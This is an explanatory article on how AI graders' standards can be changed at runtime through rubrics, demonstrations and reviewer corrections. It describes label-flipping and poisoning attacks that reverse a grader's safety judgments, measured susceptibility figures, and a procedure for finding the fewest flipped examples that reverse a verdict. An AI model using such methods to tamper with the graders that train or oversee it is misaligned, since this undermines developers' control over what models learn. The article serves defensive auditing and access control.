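# Who should be allowed to change what an AI grader rewards at runtime

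## What sets a grader's standard while it is running

A grader is a model or program that scores or ranks the outputs of another model. AI developers use graders to train language models, to score them on benchmarks, and to filter text before it enters a dataset or reaches a user, largely because people cannot read enough outputs themselves. A grading standard is everything that determines what the grader prefers on a given call. In the older design, the standard is stored in the grader's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Many newer graders take much of their standard from text that arrives with each request, either a rubric (written criteria for the grader to apply) or demonstrations (labelled examples of what to prefer). Whoever supplies that text can change what the grader rewards without changing its weights, which is called a runtime change.

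### How a score becomes a change in a model

Graders have their most direct influence in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores that its own outputs earn. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, sets out the loop. The trained model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a reward model (a grader that returns a number) scores them, and an optimiser uses the scores to adjust the trained model's weights. A run often repeats this for thousands or millions of batches. Each adjustment has the form

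change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(answer | prompt)

where π(answer | prompt) is the probability that the trained model assigns to the answer, ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability, and A, the advantage, measures how far the answer's score lies above or below the average. A positive A makes the answer more likely next time and a negative A makes it less likely.

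Suppose a user asks how to keep fresh basil, and the model being trained writes one brief answer and one thorough one. The grader gives the brief answer 2.0 and the thorough one 0.5. The average is 1.25, so the brief answer has an advantage of +0.75 and the thorough one −0.75, and the optimiser shifts the model towards brevity. Each shift is tiny, but if the scores favour brevity across a million prompts, the model becomes terse. The update doesn't record why the brief answer scored higher, so a score from a tampered standard has the same effect as the same score from a sound one.

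Filtering is a simpler way for a grader to affect the trained model. In *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course, Lambert describes rejection sampling, in which a developer generates perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, scores them all, and trains on the best. Which answers are kept depends on the selection rule as well as the scores. In Lambert's table of five prompts with four answers each, keeping the top answer to each prompt covers all five prompts, while keeping the five highest scores overall takes two answers from one prompt and none from another. A developer can also skip the training and show the user the best-scoring answer, in which case the grader affects what people see but does not change the model.

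People use benchmark grades to decide which model to release or which training recipe to keep, though the grades don't change any weights themselves. *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, shows how many sources can contribute to such a grade. A template combines the question, the answer, a criterion and a set of instructions into the grader's input. The criterion usually comes from a field in the dataset, the instructions from the test's author, and the answer from the model under evaluation. Default settings also affect the standard. If nobody names a grader model, the software uses the model under evaluation, which then grades its own work. Unless the test's author configures it otherwise, the grader runs at its provider's default settings, often with some randomness, so a borderline answer can pass on one run and fail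 on the next.

### A standard held in weights

The classic grader in reinforcement learning is the classifier reward model: a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which an annotator has picked the better one. To connect numbers with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

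P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For the basil answers, the score difference is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, the probability that the brief answer wins is 1/1.22, or roughly 82%. Adding ten to both scores would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

Training adjusts the weights to make the annotators' choices more probable by minimising −log P for each labelled pair. If the annotator chose the brief answer, to which the model gave an 82% probability, the loss is only 0.20 and the weights barely change. If the annotator chose the thorough one, the loss is 1.70 and a much larger update raises the thorough answer's score and lowers the other. Over many thousands of pairs, the weights come to reflect the annotators' preferences. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.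 It reduces everything a person might care about in an answer to one number.

Once such a grader has been trained, its developers can change its preferences only by training it again. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) treats this as a defect, but it looks more like an advantage for security, because anyone who wants to change the standard must either gain access to the training data or training system, or replace the weights.

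### A standard that arrives with the call

The alternative is a judge, a general language model that a developer prompts to evaluate things. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function:

R = P_θ(X, C)

X is the set of samples being evaluated, with one for an absolute score, two for a comparison and more for a ranking. C is the evaluation context, which may include task instructions, criteria, demonstrations, a prompt template or earlier conversation. R is the verdict, and θ is the weights, which stay fixed during evaluation. Changing C can change R even when X and θ stay the same, so inspecting the weights alone cannot show what the judge will reward.

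The rubric is the part of C that people can most easily read. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs. Some rubrics score several dimensions separately, while others break quality down into yes-or-no items. The item "Answers the question in its first sentence" would favour the brief basil answer, and "Covers trimming, water changes and wilted leaves" would favour the thorough one. If a rubric contains both items, their weights determine which answer scores higher.

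Demonstrations work through in-context learning. When a language model's input contains several solved examples of a task, its output tends to follow their pattern. If a judge receives eight pairs of answers with the preferred one marked in each, then a ninth pair without a mark, its verdict on the ninth will tend to follow the other eight. The model's weights don't change. The pattern exists only in the intermediate calculations for that call and doesn't carry over to the next. Hong and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, processes context as though it had applied a small update to the weights of one of its layers. On that account, a demonstration edits the grader for a single call.

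A rubric states its rule, but a grader given demonstrations has to infer the rule, and several rules may fit. If the shorter answer wins in all eight example pairs, it may also be the more confident answer each time, or the one without a list. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues mathematically that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the underlying reward in context, but that adding the time each person took to choose supplies the missing information. Anyone reviewing a set of demonstrations faces the same ambiguity, because each label can look reasonable while the set as a whole teaches a rule nobody intended.

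### The same two answers under reversed demonstrations

The grader that Hong and colleagues built keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but lets the scores depend on the demonstrations C:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(u(a, C) − u(b, C))

It also produces a second number for how much evidence the context provides. Suppose a grader of this type receives the basil question with eight demonstrations, each marking a brief answer as preferred and a thorough one as rejected. Using invented scores, it gives the brief basil answer 2.0 and the thorough one 0.5, so the brief answer has the same 82% probability of winning as before. Somebody then swaps the labels in all eight demonstrations without changing the answers. If the grader follows the new labels completely, the two scores swap and the probability that the brief answer wins drops to 18%.

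In a reinforcement learning run, the advantages change sign with the scores, so the optimiser now pushes the trained model towards thoroughness as strongly as it pushed towards brevity an hour earlier. The prompts, the training code and the grader's weights have not changed, so a checksum of those weights (a short fingerprint computed from a file to detect alteration) would match before and after.

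A real grader's preferences can be reversed, though not completely. When Hong and colleagues reversed the labels on safety and honesty examples, their grader followed the reversed preference on up to 89% of new pairs of answers, even where that meant favouring the more harmful or dishonest one.

### Who edits what, and what trace it leaves

A grading standard can be set by weights, rubric text or demonstrations, and these change in quite different ways.

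Changing a grader's weights is normally a job for machine-learning engineers with access to a training system. The change takes effect after a training run and a deployment, which may take hours or weeks. It would be hard to make by accident, and it leaves a new file with a different checksum, usually along with training logs and a bill for computing time.

Rubrics belong to whoever runs the evaluation, and revising them is routine. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which practitioners or automated optimisation procedures refine the wording based on small samples of results. A revision takes effect on the next call that loads it. Version control preserves the old wording, the new wording and the editor's name, while a text box on a settings page may keep only the latest version. Being able to read the rubric is of limited help to a reviewer,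 since the paper documents rubric-induced preference drift, in which an edit that still passes its benchmark systematically shifts a judge's preferences on one domain.

Demonstrations have the most varied set of editors. An annotator may write them, a curator may choose them, a user may supply them, or a retrieval program may select a new set for every request. With retrieval, two consecutive calls can run under different standards even though nobody has edited anything in between. One new item in the example bank might influence thousands of later calls or none, depending on how often the program selects it. The only dependable way to trace these changes is to log the complete input to each call, but such logs are bulky and teams have some reason not to keep them.

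These places also affect one another. When a grader's verdicts become training labels, a preference that began as a sentence in its rubric ends up in another model's weights. Restoring the old sentence is quick and repairs the grader, but it doesn't correct the model that has already learned from the labels.

### Why developers want runtime standards

Developers have good reasons not to freeze a reward model, even though freezing it might seem the obvious choice for security. Preferences change faster than training schedules do, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation* presents a way to infer them from examples instead of retraining at every change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* makes a similar case for filtering. Its safeguard models classify messages against a policy that the developer writes and supplies with each call, so the developer can revise the policy and try again at once.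 A conventional classifier has to learn the same boundary indirectly from many labelled examples.

Labels may also be scarce. For reward models in Indic languages with little training data, *Relic* (2025) retrieves relevant examples from a bank and places them before the answer to be scored. Users also differ. A voice assistant needs the brief basil answer and a gardening course needs the thorough one, and a single grader can serve both with two sets of demonstrations. Hong and colleagues add that people's preferences are often mixtures that nobody can list in advance, so examples express them more naturally than a fixed list of objectives. However, Lambert notes that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of grading, but that developers use them widely because they are cheaper to set up.

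Preference demonstrations like those Hong and colleagues use are only one current way to set a grader's standard. Another is to have the grader write its own principles. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader trained to do this, DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles for each query, critiques the answers against them, and then extracts scores. Grading improved with better principles in a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, where the language model Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1 without principles, 64.0 with principles it had generated, and 68.0 with principles the researchers had kept because they led to correct verdicts. DeepSeek-GRM derives its principles from both the query and the answers it is evaluating, so the output of the model being trained helps shape the criteria used to grade it.

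In robotics, the standard can be a recording. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a video comparator once on general footage, then gives it one successful demonstration per task. A robot earns reward when its recent movement matches a later stage of the demonstration than it had reached before, provided the match is confident enough. The confidence threshold comes from the same recording, so whoever supplies the video sets both the goal and the strictness of the test. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) turns demonstrations into text instead. One model proposes new wordings of the task instruction for a second model, the grader, and the procedure keeps a wording only if it improves the grader's verdicts on a few recorded attempts. The text is final before the robot starts learning, which is useful for security because it confines legitimate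 edits to a known period.

### Authority over the text

In each of these designs, whoever can change the text or the recording can change the reward. If an organisation restricts access to its grader's weights but lets forty people edit the rubric, it has given those forty people control over what its models learn. Hong and colleagues recognise the danger in their own system and call for restricting access to unsafe steering demonstrations, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters active whatever preference the demonstrations imply. They do not settle who should have that access or who decides which demonstrations are unsafe.

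Three concepts from security practice apply here. Integrity means that the standard in use is the one that was approved. For a grader, this must cover the whole assembled input and the settings as well as the weights. Authorization means that the person, program or model making a change has permission to make that particular change. Provenance is a verifiable record of where an item came from, who made it and what has happened to it since.

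Authorization, integrity and provenance don't establish whether a standard is good, so someone also has to check its content. Suppose an annotator with editing rights swaps the eight basil labels by mistake, and a hurried colleague approves the file. The change is authorized, and integrity holds because the file in use exactly matches the approved one. Provenance records can be used to find out who swapped the labels and when, which helps with the repair, but not to determine that the swap was wrong. Or suppose an engineer without editing rights notices the error and corrects it directly on the server. The grader now rewards what its owners wanted, but the correction broke both integrity and authorization.

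These concepts are hard to apply to graders that write their own criteria. DeepSeek-GRM generates new principles for every query, so its owners cannot approve them in advance or check them against an approved text. The owners can protect the weights and instructions that generate the principles from tampering, and they can log each set of principles with the resulting score.

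## Measuring how far supplied examples can move a grader

An organisation should find out how far demonstrations can move a grader before it decides who may supply them. If 64 reversed examples barely move the grader, tightening a loose editing policy isn't urgent, but if four can reverse its safety judgments, anyone who can add four examples controls those judgments. Published results cover most of the range between these cases. The best place to start is Hong and colleagues' grader, Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM), because they designed it to be steered and then measured how far it moved.

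### Inside a grader built to be steered

ICRM gives each answer a utility score, u, which works like an ordinary reward, and a confidence score, s, for the evidence in the demonstrations. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the model combines them as follows:

μ = sigmoid(u_w − u_l)

τ = softplus(s_w) + softplus(s_l) + 1, with softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x)

Here μ is the probability that w wins, and τ, the concentration, sets how tightly the model's estimate clusters around μ. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. Suppose the brief basil answer has an 82% chance of winning. The curve's standard deviation is about 16 percentage points if τ is 5 and about 5 points if τ is 50. The brief answer is favored in both cases, but the 82% estimate is much more certain when τ is 50.

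Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = −E[log z] + (λ/N) × KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

Here z is the unknown true probability that the preferred answer wins, and N is the number of demonstrations. The first term falls as the model favours the annotator's choice more strongly. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Under Beta(1, 1), every probability is equally likely, so this term pulls the model back towards favouring neither answer. Dividing λ by N weakens the pull as the number of demonstrations grows.

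Hong and colleagues trained the base versions of two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, because later training would already have given the models preferences. The data were labelled answer pairs from Skywork-Preferences-v0.2. Before each training pair they placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 other pairs from the same data, with the answers marked "chosen" and "rejected" but no instruction explaining the marks. One pass through the data took 512 weight updates on four GPUs, so a small team could build a grader like this. They tried λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and used Qwen3-4B with λ = 0.1 for most of their tests because its response to mixed demonstrations was the best calibrated.

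### What the theorem limits

Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, a wider gap between the two scores always helps, so training can push a model towards certainty. Hong and colleagues prove that their loss has a single minimum at a finite level of confidence. The algebra is short. Apart from a constant, the loss equals λ/N times the divergence between the model's distribution and Beta(1 + N/λ, 1). It is therefore lowest when the two coincide, which gives

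μ* = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ) and τ* = 2 + N/λ

With λ = 0.1, N/λ is 10N, so each demonstration in effect adds ten imaginary wins for the preferred answer to a starting tally of one win and one loss.

| Demonstrations (N) | Penalty weight (λ/N) | Loss-minimising mean (μ*) | Concentration (τ*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 11/12, about 91.7% | 12 |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 81/82, about 98.8% | 82 |
| 16 | 0.00625 | 161/162, about 99.4% | 162 |

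These are targets for a model that could set its outputs separately for every pair. A real network shares its weights across all pairs, so it will miss the targets by some margin. The penalty applies only during training. After that, the weights stay fixed and only the demonstrations steer the model.

The result bounds how confident the grader should become, but N in the formula is only the number of demonstrations. The formula doesn't account for who chose them or whether they were labelled honestly, so sixteen examples from a saboteur count as much as sixteen from the grader's owner. This limits what the result shows about security.

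### How far ICRM moved

One test used RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs in chat, safety, code and mathematics. With correctly labelled demonstrations from the same domain, average accuracy over four runs rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. Chat gained most, rising from 48.2% to 70.1%, while code rose only from 50.2% to 55.4%. A static Bradley–Terry reward model scored 70.2% with no demonstrations, so the 64 examples mostly gave ICRM a standard that the static model already had in its weights. With only one example, the choice of example mattered a great deal. On safety, the standard deviation between runs was 15.4 points with one demonstration and 0.5 points with 64.

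The reversal test used SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and HHH Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. ICRM followed the swapped labels on up to 89% of new pairs, and did so more often as N grew. Hong and colleagues call this directional steerability.

Calibrated steerability is a finer measure. The researchers drew demonstrations from SafeRLHF and flipped the labels on 0% to 100% of them, in steps of 10%. They tested the grader on pairs of human-written responses to moral dilemmas instead, and measured the percentage of its verdicts that matched the flipped preference. The two percentages are equal in a perfectly calibrated grader. The calibration error is the average gap between them over the eleven flip ratios, and it fell from 0.099 at N = 8 to 0.076 at N = 64. An ordinary prompted judge using Qwen3-4B had larger errors at every size they tested.

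The KL penalty seems to be responsible for much of this. In tests of variants on SafeRLHF itself, the version with the λ/N penalty had an error of 0.24 at N = 4 and 0.10 at N = 32. Without the penalty, the error at N = 32 was 0.25. A grader whose verdicts matched the flipped preference half the time, regardless of the labels, would have an error of 0.27. One that ignored flipped labels until they reached half, then switched completely, would have an error of 0.23. An owner needs to know which of these a grader resembles but can't tell from the error alone.

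Correctly labelled examples can also move a grader's standard. Hong and colleagues mixed two kinds of correctly labelled safety example, some showing that a model should answer a harmless request and others showing that it should refuse a dangerous one. As the share of the first kind rose, the grader became more accurate on harmless requests and less accurate on dangerous ones. An editor who adds good examples of helpfulness may therefore unintentionally weaken the grader's preference for refusals.

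### Sixteen flipped labels out of 64

If somebody flips 16 of a grader's 64 demonstrations, the flip ratio is 0.25, so a perfectly calibrated grader would follow the flipped preference in a quarter of comparable verdicts. Allowing for ICRM's average error of 0.076, a reasonable working range is roughly 17% to 33%.

This is an estimate. The error is an average over eleven ratios, none of them exactly 0.25, and the gap could be several times larger at one ratio than at another. A verdict that matches the flipped preference may also have matched it before any labels were flipped. If the grader already got 8% of pairs wrong with clean demonstrations, a total of 25% means that about 17% of pairs are newly wrong. "Comparable" has to mean the same grader, similar material and labels flipped at random. Someone who chooses which 16 to flip, or hides the change by covert poisoning, might do much better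 than someone who flips labels at random.

### The examples as a training reward

For reinforcement learning, Hong and colleagues multiplied ICRM's two outputs to get an answer's reward, softplus(s) × u. The demonstrations affect both factors, so they affect both the direction and the size of the reward.

Qwen3-1.7B, another small base model, was trained on mathematics problems. ICRM's demonstrations were eight pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to other problems. On MATH500, a test of 500 problems, the base model scored 37.2%. Training raised this to 50.4% with an exact-match verifier, which checks the final answer against the known one, to 51.4% with a conventional reward model, and to 53.8% with ICRM.

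ICRM beat the verifier by 3.4 points, but scored only 50.2% with λ = 0.5, so the choice of λ mattered as much as the method. For an owner, the more important result is that eight examples were enough to specify the reward for a whole training run. Hong and colleagues did not train a model on reversed demonstrations, so it is unknown how completely it would learn the reversed preference.

### Graders that move less

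Static reward models did not benefit from Hong and colleagues' demonstrations. The Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 70.2% with no demonstrations to 67.8% with 64, and that of GRM, another static model, fell from 68.2% to 64.9%. Well-chosen examples can still move a static model, however. *Relic* tested a static Skywork reward model on safety data translated into Santali, a language it handled badly. Accuracy was 43.8% with no examples and 45.9% with random ones, but 67.9% when a trained retrieval program picked them. The researchers had trained that program on the reward model's own scores, so it learned which examples moved the model in the right direction. Someone could presumably train a similar program to pick examples that move the model in the wrong direction.

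*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that graders are not easily steered by supplied examples. It studies personalised reward models, which infer a user's tastes from that user's earlier choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels in selected examples changed only 14.05% of initially correct predictions. The models did use the examples, since including them raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48.4% to 97.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics a user had asked about, and failed to connect each label with its answer.

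The 14% and 89% figures measure different things. Hong and colleagues counted verdicts that agreed with the reversed labels, and they trained their grader specifically to read a standard from varying numbers of examples. Wang and colleagues counted verdicts that changed, in models that could also draw on a user's history. Treating the lower figure as a safeguard would be a mistake, because Wang and colleagues regard it as a defect and propose a repair. In their repair, the grader makes a small temporary update to its weights for each labelled pair, and swapping the labels in a pair reverses the direction of that update. An owner who installs this sort of improvement for personalisation should expect the grader to become easier to reverse.

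Long written profiles also steer graders imperfectly. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested six judges and reward models on 165,888 preference pairs that varied in values and style. Without any information about the user, the best model chose the right answer 42% of the time. With a full profile of about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style preferences, it reached about 75%. With only the relevant statements (the oracle setting), accuracy was over 99%, partly because they had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly under those conditions. Even so, the gap of about 25 points suggests that irrelevant material weakens an instruction's effect. A short, relevant insertion may therefore have far more effect than tests with long profiles suggest.

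Graders are also easier to move in a direction they already favour. When values and style conflicted and the profile gave neither priority, the models in Ghate and colleagues' tests tended to follow the user's preferred style. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) found a similar imbalance in a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos. The researchers gave it four examples and varied how many ended in acceptance. On one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 58.0% when three of its examples were rejections and 86.0% when three were acceptances, so testing only the first set would have made it look stable. The size of the effect is uncertain because each skew was tested with only one set of examples, and the set with more acceptances also had a different mix of question types. A second dataset and a separate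 test with single examples both pointed the same way.

The wording of the task can matter as much as the model. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that judges given a modified definition of safety changed their verdicts far more often when the prompt described the task as arbitrary classification than as safety evaluation. Some models were consistently easier to move than others; GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. The paper varied definitions, not demonstrations, but for the same reason a test of demonstrations could misjudge how far they move a grader if its prompt differs from the one used in production.

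### A proved limit that gives little protection

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* contains a proof that might seem to cap the power of demonstrations. The authors analyse a transformer with a single simplified layer. Each demonstration l has a label z_l, which is +1 or −1 depending on which answer won, and a list of numbers φ_l describing how the two answers differ. The model's score for a new pair, described by φ_q, is

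score = (1/N) × Σ z_l φ_lᵀ U φ_q

where U is a matrix fixed during training. In effect each demonstration casts a vote, weighted by its relevance to the new pair. The authors prove that for some populations and some people, the resulting probabilities stay wrong even with unlimited demonstrations and perfect training. A choice records which answer a person preferred but not how strongly, and a fixed U cannot recover the missing strength for everyone.

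In simulations, the simple model's accuracy fell from 93.6% on familiar kinds of preference to 78.3% on unfamiliar ones. The accuracy of GPT-2, a full transformer, fell from 92.5% to 69.4%. Adding people's response times raised accuracy on the unfamiliar kinds to 89.1% for the simple model and 87.5% for GPT-2.

The limit applies to how precisely labels can convey a new preference and does not prevent them from reversing an old one. If somebody swaps every label in the formula above, each z_l changes sign, so the score changes sign and every verdict reverses. Swapping a random quarter of the labels halves the score on average but usually leaves its sign unchanged. A grader of this type would change few verdicts until nearly half its labels were wrong, and then a great many at once, whereas Hong and colleagues were aiming for a proportional response.

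### How many examples it takes

Most teams would want to test with only a handful of examples, and some evidence supports this for ordinary judging. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which evaluates how well judges can replace human annotators, varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets. Results usually changed little beyond three to five examples, though two Gemini models kept improving up to fifteen on one dataset.

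Reversing a grader's judgments may take more than five examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) tested a language model on financial statements with swapped sentiment labels and found that the model needed substantially more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to adopt a persona. A test that stops at five examples could therefore pass a grader that would reverse its judgments after forty.

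Adding more examples can also keep affecting a grader after one measure of the effect has levelled off. Song, Zheng and Luo (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help Long-Context LLM Judges?*, gave GPT-4o up to 128 examples of graded answers to school mathematics problems. Agreement between repeated gradings rose but levelled off by 64 examples, while the rated quality of the gradings kept rising. GPT-4o produced those ratings itself, so they are weak evidence of better judgment, but they do suggest that its behaviour was still changing at the top of the range.

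Examples can also steer a grader without appearing in its prompt. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that runs a model on labelled examples and averages the outputs of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. The method then searches for the most useful heads and inserts their averages whenever the model grades something new. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 72.0% with no examples and 74.6% with eight in the prompt. Using this method, it scored 76.1% with 12 examples and 77.2% with 130.

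The difference was much larger on pairs that set a correct answer against a longer, incorrect one. The judge chose correctly 1.4% of the time with no examples and 8.7% with eight in the prompt, while the new method reached 78.4% using 80 examples. The different numbers of examples make this an unfair comparison between methods, but a weak response to examples in the prompt doesn't show that examples can't change a judge's verdicts. The method needs access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model. The paper also suggests that few-example methods work best on well-specified tasks, and its main example is safety. That is unwelcome because safety verdicts are the ones an owner would least want to change.

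### A test for a particular grader

These results differ too much to assume that a figure from one grader applies to another, so the owner has to run the test. The procedure below varies the number of demonstrations and the flip ratio, as Hong and colleagues did, and adds some controls.

1. Assemble a reference set, a fixed collection of cases with trusted labels, with perhaps 200 ordinary pairs. Add a separate group of pairs whose verdict should never reverse, such as a refusal set against working instructions for a bomb.

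2. Measure the noise before changing any labels, by running the grader several times on identical inputs. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that tested 25 judges with reworded requests, recommends reporting stability against such a repeat baseline. If 5% of verdicts change on simple repetition, a 5% change after flipping labels means nothing.

3. Use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 demonstrations, with flip ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Some ratios are impossible with one or two demonstrations, which leaves 30 combinations. Five random draws of each over 200 pairs come to 30,000 comparisons. One draw is not enough, because accuracy in one of Ahmad and colleagues' single-example tests ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the draw. If production prompts hold more than 64 examples, the test should too.

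4. Keep the production wording, settings and order of examples while varying the labels. For a grader that accepts or rejects single answers, skew the labels towards acceptance and then towards rejection, and report the two results separately.

5. Record the score margin as well as the verdict. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows why, using static reward models with randomly swapped training labels. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average margin in one model, and 33% did so in another, but pairwise accuracy did not fall in step. A shrinking margin can reveal that a grader is close to reversing while its verdicts still look normal.

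6. Plot the flip ratio against the share of verdicts that differ from the unflipped run, with one curve for each number of demonstrations. A nearly flat curve means that the labels have little influence, at least by this route. A steady slope means that each bad label does some damage. A sudden step is the most deceptive result, because a grader just below it looks safe and may be one example away from reversal.

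7. For each pair that should never reverse, start from a clean set and flip one demonstration at a time until the verdict changes. Repeat this with different draws and orders, and write down the lowest count.

The lowest count matters more than the average, since an attacker needs only one combination that works. If half the draws need nine flipped examples out of 16 but one draw needs three, the recorded figure should be three. Even if 300 independent trials produce no reversals, the true reversal rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence, and random draws will miss combinations that somebody could find by searching. The count also applies only to the grader and prompt tested, so a new model version or template requires a new run. Until then, the rules on who may supply examples should treat anyone who can change three of those 16 as able to reverse the verdict.

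## Listing everyone and everything that can change the standard

If three flipped examples can reverse a grader's verdict, its owner needs to know everyone who can supply that many. The owner should list every write path, meaning any way a person, program or model can change the grading standard. The rubric file is an obvious one. Others are easier to overlook, such as the thumbs-up button on a product or the answers of the model the grader is helping to train.

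### Building the inventory

An engineer can start with one real call to the grader, including its complete input and settings, and trace each part of the input to its origin. A single demonstration may trace back to a retrieval program, a reviewer, a user and a model, and all four go on the list. The engineer then adds anything outside the input that affects the score, such as the grader's weights, the code that turns a verdict into a number, and the file that stores the number.

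The list needs testing, preferably on a copy of the system. The engineer adds a harmless nonsense word through each path on the list and checks for it in the grader's logged inputs. This shows how quickly a change takes effect and whether anyone has to approve it.

For an imaginary company that trains a gardening assistant, the finished inventory might look like this:

| Path | Who holds it | Review today | Speed of effect | Trace left |
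|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric in the code repository | Eight engineers | One colleague approves | Next deployment | Full version history |
| Corrections to the judge's scores | Twelve reviewers | None | A minute or two | Entry in an editable dataset |
| Reward function for a training job | Five cloud engineers | None for the latest version | Possibly mid-job | Audit log of published versions |
| Reference answers in the training file | Data team | Spot checks | Next job | New file |
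| Policy sent to a message classifier | Three application teams | Code review | Next call | Whatever each application logs |
| Users' votes | Anyone with an account | None | Next training round | Vote records |
| Instructions that the judge rewrites | The judge, and anyone who supplies cases | None | After four cases | None unless someone saves each version |
| Reward model that trains alongside the assistant | The training program | None during a run | Next training step | Saved copies of the weights |
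| Choice of judge model | Outside provider | None by the company | Provider's shutdown date | Provider's notice |
| The assistant's own answers | The assistant | None | Same call | Logged input |
| Stored scores | Any program that can write to the results file | None | Immediate | Often none |

The company should look first at the paths that have no review and take effect within minutes. It should also look for paths that work in combination. For example, one widely available feature makes it possible for a well-meaning reviewer to copy a user's misleading question into the judge's instructions.

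### Corrections that become demonstrations

LangSmith, LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring applications built on language models, has a feature that feeds reviewers' corrections back into a judge. When someone sets up a judge with this feature, LangSmith creates a dataset for corrections. A reviewer who disagrees with a score changes it and attaches an explanation. Within a minute or two the case appears in the dataset, and later calls to the judge can include it as a demonstration. By default, each call uses five demonstrations, which LangSmith picks at random if the dataset holds more.

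Suppose the judge gives the brief basil answer full marks. A reviewer lowers the score and writes, "Good answers explain how to trim the stems." Two minutes later, the judge may have that sentence in its prompt when it grades an answer about tomato blight. The reviewer meant to comment on one answer but has written something close to a general rule. Flipping a label can't add such a rule, so tests that only flip labels will underestimate what a reviewer can change through this feature.

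The rest of the demonstration comes from the logged case, which contains the user's question and the application's answer. A user can therefore write text that ends up in the judge's prompt, but only if a reviewer corrects the judge's score for that case. People with access to the dataset can edit the demonstrations directly.

LangChain's instructions include no approval step between a correction and its use. An owner must check separately which accounts can correct scores and which can edit the dataset, because these may belong to different people. The feature doesn't work with judges that load their prompts from LangChain's shared prompt library, so a company may have this path on only some of its judges. Because of the random draw, one bad correction in a large dataset will reach only some calls, which makes it less harmful but harder to notice.

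### Reward functions in managed training

In managed reinforcement fine-tuning, a cloud provider runs the training job while the customer supplies the data and the grader. Whether anyone can change the grader during training depends on whether the provider copies it into the job or only stores its address.

OpenAI copies the grading standard into each fine-tuning job. According to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the request that creates a job contains the judge's full prompt, its scored examples, the dated name of the judge model and the formula that combines the scores. OpenAI explains how to pause and resume a job but describes no way to replace the grader in between, so a customer who wants a different grader would start a new job. A customer can also write the grader as Python code, but according to OpenAI's *Graders*, this code has no network access, so it can't download a new rubric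 during the run.

A frozen grader can still depend on data that other people supply. OpenAI's templates contain fields that the system fills from the training file or from the trained model's output. In OpenAI's worked example, half the score depends on whether the model's label matches the one in the training file, and the other half comes from a judge that compares the model's explanation with a reference explanation in the same row. Anyone who edits those rows before the job starts can change the reward without editing the grader's definition. OpenAI screens training files automatically and tests finished models in 13 safety categories, but neither check is meant to catch wrong reference answers on ordinary topics such as basil.

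OpenAI is now closing this service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, the only model that customers could train this way, and 6 January 2027 as the date from which existing customers can create no new fine-tuning jobs. The closure can also change the standard, because four of the models that customers could choose as judges had the same October shutdown date. A customer who relied on one had to move the rubric to another model, which may apply the same words differently. OpenAI also scheduled the removal of prompts stored on its dashboard for 30 November and told customers to move the text into their application code. If a rubric was stored there, this move transfers editing rights from dashboard users to programmers.

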